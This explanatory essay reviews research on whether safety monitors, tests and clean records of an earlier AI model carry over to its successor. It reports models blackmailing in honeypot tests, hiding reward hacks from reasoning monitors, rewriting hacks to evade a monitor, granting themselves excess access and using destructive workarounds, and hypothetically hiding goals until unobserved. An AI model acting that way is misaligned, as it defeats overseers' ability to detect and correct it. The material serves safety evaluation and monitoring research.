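In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The study covered 2,520 combinations of model, update, probe and layer (the depth in the model at which the probe reads).

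*Quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Large drops were most common for probes that detect personal information, at 57% of cases, compared with 36% for probes that detect harmful requests and 8% for probes that distinguish harmful requests from safe ones that resemble them. These percentages include layers that a developer might not have chosen for a real monitor.

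Changes in how a developer runs the model seem to matter even less than quantisation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) varied the numerical precision and the number of requests processed together. When the probe read the prompt, its accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, and fewer than one verdict in a thousand flipped. So when a probe's accuracy falls sharply after an update, the cause is more likely the change in the model than the hardware or software running it.

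A stable AUC doesn't guarantee a stable flag rate. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while a monitor flags everything above a fixed cut-off. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more cases cross the cut-off. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how flag rates changed for probes that detect harmful prompts. They set each cut-off to flag about 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then applied the same probe and cut-off to the new one. The table shows the four releases in which both the old and new versions were trained to follow instructions.

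| Update | False alarms after the update, as a multiple of before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.25 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

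After the Mistral update, the monitor missed most harmful prompts, although its AUC had hardly changed. If 1% of users' prompts are harmful before and after the update, the flag rate falls from about 1.7% to 0.4%. A developer could easily mistake this for a large improvement in users' behaviour. Applying the correction formula with the old error rates gives a negative rate of harmful prompts, which at least shows that the error rates have changed.

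Larger shifts occurred when a model went from raw text prediction to following instructions. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, but none of the 18 would have counted as a failure under Duan's AUC criteria. These comparisons used the layer that had worked best on the old model. Shire and Kim also tested other layers in their first set of updates, and large drops in AUC were rare there too.

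A developer can detect most of these shifts without new labels by rescoring a fixed set of harmless prompts after each update. Shire and Kim's check uses the mean and spread of those scores to estimate how much the false-alarm rate has changed. Across many layers in their first set of updates, it caught 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUC caught 2% of those cases. Choosing a new cut-off from the same harmless prompts brought false alarms back to the intended rate in all nine main comparisons in that set. The developer still needs labelled harmful prompts to measure what share of them the monitor catches at the new cut-off.

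When the AUC itself has fallen, the probe needs a different repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and learned a mapping from the new internal states to the old ones. In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 failed cases, but a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought it above 0.70, so a repaired probe could still be noticeably worse than the original.

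Moving a probe to a different family of models is harder, because the internal states may have a different number of dimensions. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) represents each input by how similar the model's internal state is to its states on several hundred shared examples. Every model can process the same examples, so a probe trained on these similarities can run on any of them. On BeaverTails, a collection of prompts about harmful topics, the average AUC was 0.949 on the model the probe was trained on and 0.864 on another model. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 0.875 and 0.836. Another classifier, Llama Guard 3, supplied the labels, so the scores measure agreement with that classifier and not with people.

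Those averages include some tasks and models on which the transferred probe did poorly, even though a probe trained on the new model could still detect the information. Developers can estimate in advance how well a probe will transfer by testing it on other models for which they have labels, but they need labelled output from the new model to find out whether it works there.

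## What if the earlier record also trained the new model?

Developers usually use an earlier model's conversations, failures and labels to train the next version as well as to test it. Test cases or close copies of them may end up in the training data, developers may use test scores to choose between training changes, and the new model may learn by imitating the old one's replies. Any of these can improve the new model's results on the old record without making it safer in use.

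### When test cases enter training

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried this deliberately in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their tests were *honeypots*, fictional situations that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests. The researchers then trained copies of the model on new text. One set consisted of honeypots much like the tests, in which an assistant resisted the temptation. Another contained only chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice.

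| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, assistant resists | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, assistant also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Larger set of honeypots with explanations | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

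The large honeypot set and the small advice set produced models with about the same honeypot score, but the models were not equally safe. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits that the researchers had kept separate. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. A developer who had only the honeypot score could not have told the two models apart.

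Something similar happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such honeypots. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Any test built from an earlier model's failures has this problem, because the obvious response to a failure is to write training examples that resemble it.

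### When developers choose changes by test score

A test can also lose its value without a single case entering the training data. Suppose a developer has n test cases and uses them to answer k questions, such as the failure rate of each of k trial versions. If the developer fixed all the questions in advance, then with 95% probability every answer is within

√(ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n))

of the truth. With 10,000 cases, that margin is 1.4 percentage points for one question and only 2.3 points for 1,000 questions. The error grows roughly as √(log k / n), so asking many questions costs little.

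The error can be much larger when each question can depend on earlier answers, growing as √(k/n) for k questions and n test cases. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem, known as *adaptive data analysis*. Suppose half of the 10,000 test cases are harmful requests, and a developer creates 1,000 filters that decide at random which requests to block. The luckiest filter will score about 51.6%. But if the developer reverses every filter that scored below 50% and then takes the majority vote of all 1,000, the combined filter will score about 60% on this test, while still being right only half the time on new requests.

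With the reusable holdout, the developer works freely with an open set of cases but can query a hidden set only through a program, which calculates each answer on both sets. If the two answers are close, the program returns the one from the open set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the answer from the hidden set with random noise added, and counts it toward a fixed limit on such answers. The combined filter would score about 60% on the open set and 50% on the hidden one, so the program would return a figure near 50%. The required size of the hidden set grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but it grows faster with the limit on noisy answers.

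In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a margin of one point, nearly all the random filters would get the same score back, so the developer could not tell which to reverse.

Both methods are hard to use for rare safety failures. In a test of 10,000 cases, one case changes the failure rate by 0.01 percentage points, and noise large enough to hide individual cases could easily obscure a true rate of 0.05%. The Ladder also doesn't show how badly a version did if it failed to beat the best score so far, which is often what a safety team most needs to know.

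Reuse may do less damage in practice than the mathematics allows, since few developers exploit a test as efficiently as the one with the random filters. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the models' ranking stayed largely the same, and gains on the old tests corresponded to larger gains on the new ones. If years of reuse had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost much of their lead. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder images.

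That helps someone who wants to know which of two models is better, but it is less useful to a developer who needs an actual failure rate, because the accuracy figures did not hold up. A language model's training text may also include the test, a problem that those image models mostly avoided.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests how much repeated feedback can help a language model hide reward hacking from a monitor. Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably detected and had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less noticeable. After a single rewrite, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts over ten rounds and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped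 below that level. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against the monitor. A developer who only compares the flag rates of a few training runs also gets far less feedback than the model did in that setting.

### Anthropic's safeguards against "Goodharting"

The same document uses "Goodharting" to mean that a model learns to do well on an evaluation in a narrow way, so that its score no longer reflects its behaviour in comparable situations. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Anthropic lists training on the evaluation and repeated adjustment against its results as causes.

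Anthropic filters public test sets out of its training data using *canary strings*, unique markers that test authors put in their files so that developers can find and remove those files. The company also says it built no clones or near-clones of its alignment evaluations for training, which is a stricter approach than it took with Sonnet 4.5.

When an audit finds a problem, Anthropic wants to fix it, but training directly against the audit would invalidate the audit. Staff instead build a small fixed test that recreates the problem and use it to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the audit nor the test. Staff don't use training-time monitoring, audits or deployment monitoring to develop the fix, so that these can serve as the final check.

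Anthropic used this procedure with Mythos Preview. During early use inside the company, the model sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or used destructive workarounds. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour, but wrote them without checking scores on any evaluation and did not try to copy the settings where it had occurred. If later versions behaved better in those settings, the improvement had to come from generalisation. Anthropic judges that there is a low risk that Mythos Preview was Goodharting its alignment evaluations.

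The separation is sensible, and the results of Kutasov and colleagues suggest it is worth the effort. But Anthropic acknowledges that the final check can still influence models indirectly, because the company uses its findings to decide which problems to fix. If Anthropic keeps the same audits over many generations of models, that influence can build up.

### When the old model writes the training data

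New models often learn from text that earlier models wrote. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied when this makes a bias grow. One of their examples is a set of photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, who look the same in the pictures. The most accurate model labels every new photograph "nurse". If users then post enough of these labeled photographs to double the dataset, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%, and the next model learns from that. A model that labeled a random two thirds "nurse" would be less accurate, but the share would stay at 67%.

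Let δ be the most by which a model's bias can exceed the bias of its training data. In each round, people contribute m new examples and the current model contributes k. Only k/(m + k) of the new data carries the model's bias, so in the long run the worst possible bias b satisfies

b = δ + b × k/(m + k), which gives b = δ(m + k)/m.

Taori and Hashimoto prove this limit. The bias can never exceed 2δ if people produce half of the new data, or 5δ if they produce a fifth. If people produce none of it, there is no limit. They assume that the mix of inputs stays the same and that δ does not grow with the dataset.

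The table shows experiments in which models produced 80% of the new data. The text came from GPT-2 small, a very weak model by current standards. "Random sampling" means drawing each word from the likely candidates, while "beam search" looks for the most probable continuation.

| What the researchers measured | Original human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled female, in activities where the data already leaned female | 70% | 90% | 97% |
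| Toxic text, random sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic text, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per text, random sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, beam search | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

In the image-labelling task, the first model was already 20 points above its data, so the limit of 5δ is 100 points and rules nothing out. Even when people supplied half the new labels, the share reached 95% after 16 rounds. Random sampling was much more stable than beam search because it roughly reproduces the variety in the training data. With beam search, the rate of quotation marks exceeded the theoretical limit. Feedback exaggerates whatever the first model got wrong, so it can also change results for the better, as it did with toxicity.

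An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the problem. In another experiment, half the pictures in the human data showed dogs. Over 90 rounds with 80% model-made labels, the share of pictures that the model called dogs rose by 0.8 points. Its accuracy also rose, by 1.6 points, because it had more data.

Developers usually filter old transcripts before training on them, whereas Taori and Hashimoto put every model output back into the data. Filtering can remove a bias or introduce one. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models, and that some of this data went through filters with access to the models' reasoning. Those models had learned from even earlier ones, in a chain going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A new model could therefore learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its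 reasoning even after the developer has stopped rewarding this habit.

Errors that a new model learns from an old one are hardest to notice when the old model also labels the test. Suppose version 1 mislabels 10% of harmful replies as harmless, and version 2 learns to classify replies from those labels. On a test that version 1 labelled, version 2 could score 100% while missing 10% of harmful replies.

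### When training hides what a monitor looks for

Training can also weaken the monitor without involving any test. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Hacking vocabulary fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. According to Google's safety report, as quoted by Cheng, the share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

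As a rough example, suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, 888 of them openly discussed, and that the 26% rise means 1,260 hacks at the end. About 801 of those would be openly discussed and 459 silent. A monitor that caught only the openly discussed hacks would record about 10% fewer than before. Correcting its final count with the old sensitivity of 88.8% would give an estimate of 902 hacks, still below the original 1,000, although the real number had risen to 1,260 and the silent hacks had quadrupled.

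Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. The model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. The size and speed of the effect may differ in a full production run.

Anthropic had a related accident while training Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (practice tasks that a program or another model scores), an error gave the scoring code access to the model's reasoning. The affected tasks involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work and some science and mathematics. Anthropic does not know how much this changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with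 long reasoning, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Nobody has shown that the error contributed to this increase. Comparing Mythos Preview with its predecessor Opus 4.6 won't show whether it did, since Opus 4.6 had the same error in its training.

### Live trials among the old model's users

A developer could avoid stored tests altogether by giving the new model to a small share of users. But the old model still shapes the conditions of a small trial, and Zheng and Zhao call the resulting error *algorithm adaptation bias*. Their formula can be written as

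bias = (new system's result in the trial − its result after a full launch) − (old system's result in the trial − its result in full use).

In a small trial, the old system still runs nearly everything, so the second bracket is close to zero and the error comes almost entirely from the new system. On recommendation platforms, this tends to make the new system look worse than it is. For example, changes to ranking rules showed small gains in trials and consistently larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao give no figures for these cases, and other changes made after the launches may have contributed to the larger gains.

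A new model may well look safer than it is, because people have had little time to learn its weaknesses. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 15 of every 100,000 conversations throughout, while the new one misbehaves in 10 during the trial and 18 after launch, as new attacks spread. Judging by the trial, the new model reduces misbehavior by 5 per 100,000 conversations, but launching it increases misbehavior by 3.

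Zheng and Zhao suggest training each system only on data from its own users, with equal traffic for both, but warn that this can be prohibitively expensive. A cheaper option is to expand the trial in stages, including a period at 50% of traffic, and check whether the measured difference changes as the new system's share grows. In a safety trial, this would expose half of all users to the new model before the developer knows the result.

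### Sealed tests and dated tests

The most direct protection is a *sealed test*, which nobody involved in training can read or run until a decision is due. Its main drawback is that each use partly unseals it. If a model fails and the developer fixes the problem, running the same cases again mostly shows whether the fix worked on those cases. Suppose a developer has 30,000 sealed cases. If the developer runs them all for one decision and the model has no failures, the result shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.01%. If the developer splits them into ten batches for ten decisions, a batch with no failures can only show that the rate is below about 0.1%.

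A *dated test* uses material that did not exist when the new model's training data was collected. Kutasov and colleagues relied on this in their experiments with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Both models had finished their initial training on large amounts of text before Anthropic published its blackmail scenarios, so that training could not have included them. This protection ends when a developer trains the next model on newer text. Dated tests also make comparisons over time harder, because recent cases may be easier or more difficult than old ones.

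A third model that had no exposure to either test helps to separate those explanations. Suppose the new model fails 1% of an old test and 4% of a fresh one. If the third model fails 8% of both, the fresh test is probably no harder, and the new model's low failure rate on the old test is probably partly due to training. If the third model also fails four times as often on the fresh test, that test is probably harder. The developer has to keep such a model available and be sure of what it was trained on.

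Canary strings are easy to add, but they only work if every copy of the test carries the marker and every developer filters for it, and the filter will still miss a paraphrase on someone's blog. Fixing a problem with training data that doesn't resemble the test is more reliable but much slower. Anthropic took several months to develop its remedy for blackmail. It has deliberately left some other known problems alone, including unwanted whistleblowing, because it has not yet studied their causes closely enough to fix them without just training the model to pass the test.

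## How much can an earlier version's safety record prove about its successor?

Suppose a developer has avoided all the problems described so far. The old model's record is a fair random sample with accurate labels, none of it was used to train the new model, and it contains no failures. This is close to the best evidence an earlier version can provide, but a limited number of trials can't rule out rare failures, and the new version is a different model.

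### What a clean test proves about one model

If a model fails in a share p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about

3/n,

which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A model that passes 520 prompts could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses 520 prompts as the main example because that is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Kaur calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an evaluator is unsure whether a model's harm rate is p or half of p. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

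[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The table shows the effect on an evaluator who starts out thinking that both rates are equally likely.

| Higher harm rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes all 520 prompts | Belief in the higher rate after a clean result | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 44% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 49% | 46,049 |
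| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 49.9% | 460,514 |

A clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence about harms that occur once in a hundred prompts. It is weak evidence about one-in-a-thousand harms, because a model that fails once in a thousand prompts would pass more often than not. Even a single failure would raise the evaluator's belief in the one-in-a-thousand rate, over a lower one, only from 50% to 61%. For the one-in-a-hundred rate, a single failure would lower that belief from 50% to 13%, because a model with that rate would have failed about five times.

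The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, an evaluator who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe has to cut those odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean prompts at the one-in-a-hundred rate and 9,204 at the one-in-a-thousand rate.

A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones can achieve this with far fewer trials. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the estimated probability that the model is unsafe drops from 50% to 10%. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same for a one-in-a-thousand harm. But if the campaign also succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models, its failure would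 lower the probability only to 40%. So a high success rate against unsafe models doesn't by itself make a campaign informative.

These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure the 90%, a developer has to run the campaign on a model already known to be unsafe, and the result may not carry over to a model that recognises the test. Even a campaign of a hundred attempts counts as one trial, because the attacker adjusts each attempt after seeing the last.

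Prompts in an ordinary test can overlap too. If the 520 prompts fall into groups of ten similar prompts, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the test provides only about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

Kaur also points out that a clean result puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for the population the prompts came from. Evaluators can't extend that bound to real use unless they assume some link between that population and real use. They need a similar assumption to apply one version's record to the next.

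### Adding the risk of the update

Suppose the old version had a million conversations without a failure. The rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3 per million, and if every rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the expected rate is now about 1 per million. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the update introduced a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations, or 100 times per million. This possibility alone adds

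5% × 100 = 5 expected failures per million,

five times as many as the developer expected from the old version. A billion clean conversations with the old version would not reduce that figure.

Conversations with the new version are much more useful. If the new version almost never fails apart from this possible fault, 10,000 clean conversations lower the chance of the fault from 5% to 1.9%, and 30,000 lower it to 0.26%. After 30,000, the possible fault adds an expected 0.26 failures per million conversations. A rarer fault is harder to exclude. A 5% chance of a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations adds an expected 0.5 failures per million at first, and 0.38 after 30,000 clean conversations.

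Statisticians often use a *discounted prior* to reuse old data. The *power prior*, a common version, counts each old observation as a fraction of a new one. If the developer counts each old conversation as a tenth of a new one, the million clean ones count as 100,000, and the upper limit for the new version is about 30 per million. Adding 30,000 clean conversations with the new version lowers the limit to about 23 per million.

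The discount is hard to justify, because the old data gives no basis for choosing a tenth over a thousandth. Even with the discount, a large enough record would still outweigh any doubt about the update. With a billion clean conversations and the same discount, the upper limit would be 0.03 per million, far below the 5 per million that the possible fault adds. It is safer to give the possibility of a bad update its own probability, as in the first calculation.

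The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows what can go wrong when engineers rely on an earlier version's good record. On June 4, 1996, the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into flight. An official inquiry led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to navigation software carried over from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. As part of a calculation that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, the software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that couldn't hold numbers above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value was too large and the navigation computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and had already failed in the same way.

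More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because Ariane 4 never reached those speeds. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the software in a simulation with Ariane 5's trajectory, and the same test before the launch would have exposed it. The software had stayed the same while the conditions changed, but with a new language model, both usually change.

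### Conservative assumptions about an update

Engineers have long used the failure histories of older machines to assess new ones. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) note that this is harder with software, and propose a conservative Bayesian method. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few people can justify such a detailed prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor makes only a few statements that they can defend, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

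For example, suppose a developer is 90% confident that a model's failure rate is at most 1 per million, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 10 per million. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 per million and the other 10% just above 10 per million, where a fault is most likely to survive testing while still breaking the claim. After n clean conversations, the developer's confidence in the claim is

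0.9e^(−n/1,000,000) / [0.9e^(−n/1,000,000) + 0.1e^(−n/100,000)],

which reaches 95% at about 83,000 conversations. The rule of three would require 300,000. But if the developer had started with only 50% confidence, the conservative method would require about 327,000, so the saving depends on having good reasons for the initial confidence.

With two versions, the developer also has to say how they are related. Suppose each version either practically never fails or has a fault that appears 3 times per million conversations. The developer assigns the following probabilities before and after the old version completes a million conversations without a failure.

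| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neither version has the fault | 40% | 65% |
| Both versions have the fault | 40% | 3% |
| Only the new version has the fault | 20% | 32% |

The developer's confidence that the new version is free of the fault rises from 40% to 65%. But confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one falls from 80% to 68%, because the old version now looks safer too. More old conversations would raise the 65% only to 67%. To reach 95%, the developer needs about 780,000 clean conversations with the new version. Without the old record, it would need about 1.12 million, so the million old conversations replace about 340,000 new ones.

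Research on self-driving cars also gives modest weight to an earlier version's record. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed a variant of conservative Bayesian inference because proving very low accident rates by driving alone would take more miles than is feasible. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the approach to a car that receives new software or moves to a new city. In one example, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough to support a safety claim about version A. An assessor who is 80% confident that version B is safer still needs about 170 million fatality-free miles from B to make the same claim about it.

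B needs more miles than A, even though it is thought to be safer, because the assessor starts from a weaker premise. The assessor began the test of A with some confidence that it already met its engineering goal, whereas the example assumes only that B is probably safer than A. If the assessor were certain that B was at least as safe as A, all of A's miles would count as evidence for B.

Several updates in a row may show a trend. Zhao and colleagues studied 51 months of Waymo's road tests, during which the company kept updating its software. They took the rate at which human drivers took over from the car and fitted models that predict how failure rates change as developers fix faults. Such a trend describes what updates usually do, so it is weak evidence that any particular update did not make the car less safe. Takeovers are also much more common than serious accidents, and the rates of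 the two may not fall together.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets a stricter standard, requiring test evidence to come from the same software version. It considers reusing data from earlier versions of machine-learning components probably infeasible, because people can't explain how the components work. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) is more optimistic about reusing evidence when a car stays in the same city while the season changes. In that case, weather and traffic statistics can support a judgement that the new conditions are no more dangerous. Language model developers have no comparably direct evidence that retraining has left a model's dangerous behaviour unchanged.

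A developer can limit the damage from a wrong judgement by releasing a new version in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes Bishop and colleagues' proposal for "confidence bootstrapping", which uses conservative predictions about the near future to decide how fast to expand the release. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a version practically never fails and has no idea how often it would fail otherwise. The risk of at least one failure in the first stage could be as high as 10%. If that stage has no failures and the next is the same size, the risk in the next is at most 2.6%, whatever the unknown failure rate. If the next stage is ten times as large, the risk could be as high as 7.3%.

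### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

Developers also use earlier models as evidence about dangers that they can't easily count. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026 considers whether Claude Mythos Preview might have coherent, dangerous goals of its own. Part of the case that it doesn't rests on experience with prior models, and the argument goes as follows:

1. Earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, weren't good enough at deception to hide such goals reliably across a huge number of conversations, including high-stakes ones.
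2. If any of them had been pursuing such goals, Anthropic would therefore expect to have seen warning signs.
3. Anthropic saw none after releasing them.
4. Its development process therefore tends to produce models without such goals, at least when the models are broadly similar to the earlier ones.

Anthropic gives this argument less weight than before because the capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is larger than between previous releases. It still considers the argument valid because the parts of development that matter most for alignment have changed less. It also cites experiments in which small changes to its training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Those experiments used the much less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic says significantly limits how far the findings apply to Mythos Preview.

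Anthropic names two ways the argument could fail. Someone could corrupt one model's training data without affecting the others, or a model could behave well for many months after release to avoid any risk of being caught. Anthropic thinks the second is very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, because it would expect less careful models to have failed visibly first.

A more general objection is that one model's properties need not hold in the next. The first step of the argument depends on models being bad at hiding their goals, a weakness that better models may lose. Suppose a model with hidden goals would give itself away 99% of the time at one level of ability and 50% of the time at the next. If we start with a 10% chance that a model has hidden goals, a clean record would lower that chance to about 0.1% in the first case and about 5% in the second. A clean record therefore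 becomes less reassuring as models improve.

The number of models is also small. A billion conversations with one model provide a lot of evidence about that model, but they are only one trial of the process that produced it. If a developer had trained ten models and somehow knew that none had hidden goals, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the process produces a model with hidden goals would still be 26%. This assumes the developer used the same process for all ten models and will use it for the next.

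The best reply is that Anthropic has more evidence than a count of past successes. It knows how its training process has changed, looks for incentives that could produce dangerous goals, and can test how well the new model hides its actions. If the new model is also bad at hiding them, its own clean record is good evidence, and Anthropic no longer has to rely on the records of earlier models. This reply is persuasive for small updates. For a large jump in ability, most of the support comes from new tests, and the old record is mainly a reason to start with low suspicion. Anthropic also used other evidence, including an alignment audit and monitoring during training, and judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for previous models.

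Known faults may carry over more reliably than clean records. For example, Opus 4.6 also used concerning workarounds like those Anthropic found in Mythos Preview. The argument about hidden goals doesn't cover this sort of recklessness. A developer who has seen it in one model should probably expect it in the next until tests show otherwise.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would be *safety cases*, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats safety cases as a long-term aim, partly because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

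According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜淑情, OpenAI's training guidelines require someone outside the team that wrote the safety case to write a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run. OpenAI also wants a plan for immediately pausing all affected runs if a new problem could invalidate the safety case. This is sensible for inherited evidence, since a discovery about one model may undermine an assumption that supported several others.

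### Looking for rare failures more efficiently

Replaying old conversations tests the new model directly, but it misses the rarest failures. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate how likely such failures are.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst queries in a test. A query that produces a safe reply today may produce a harmful one in every 10,000 attempts. The researchers call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. They estimate it for each query in a test, take the ten highest values and fit a line to

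−ln(−ln p)

against the logarithm of how rare such a query is.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third for each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. Developers can therefore use a test of 1,000 queries to anticipate a problem that would appear only after release.

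The researchers tested this with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

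Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a model can calculate that in a single pass. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and looked for a telltale keyword. The method's predictions were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether any query would produce the keyword more than half the time. The probabilities in this test were larger and easier to measure than those in the other tests.

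The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same population. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often be representative of future ones, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a new model and that people find new uses for it. They also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of queries.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate even smaller probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, that a model would output a particular token. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers and inputs drawn from simple random distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. They checked the results against about 4.3 billion random samples.

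One approach searches for inputs that are likely to produce the rare token, then uses importance weights to correct for the search. It can fail if the search finds no such inputs. The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such an input. One version splits the model's internal state on each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 real inputs produce about 4.3 billion artificial states, some of which may yield the token.

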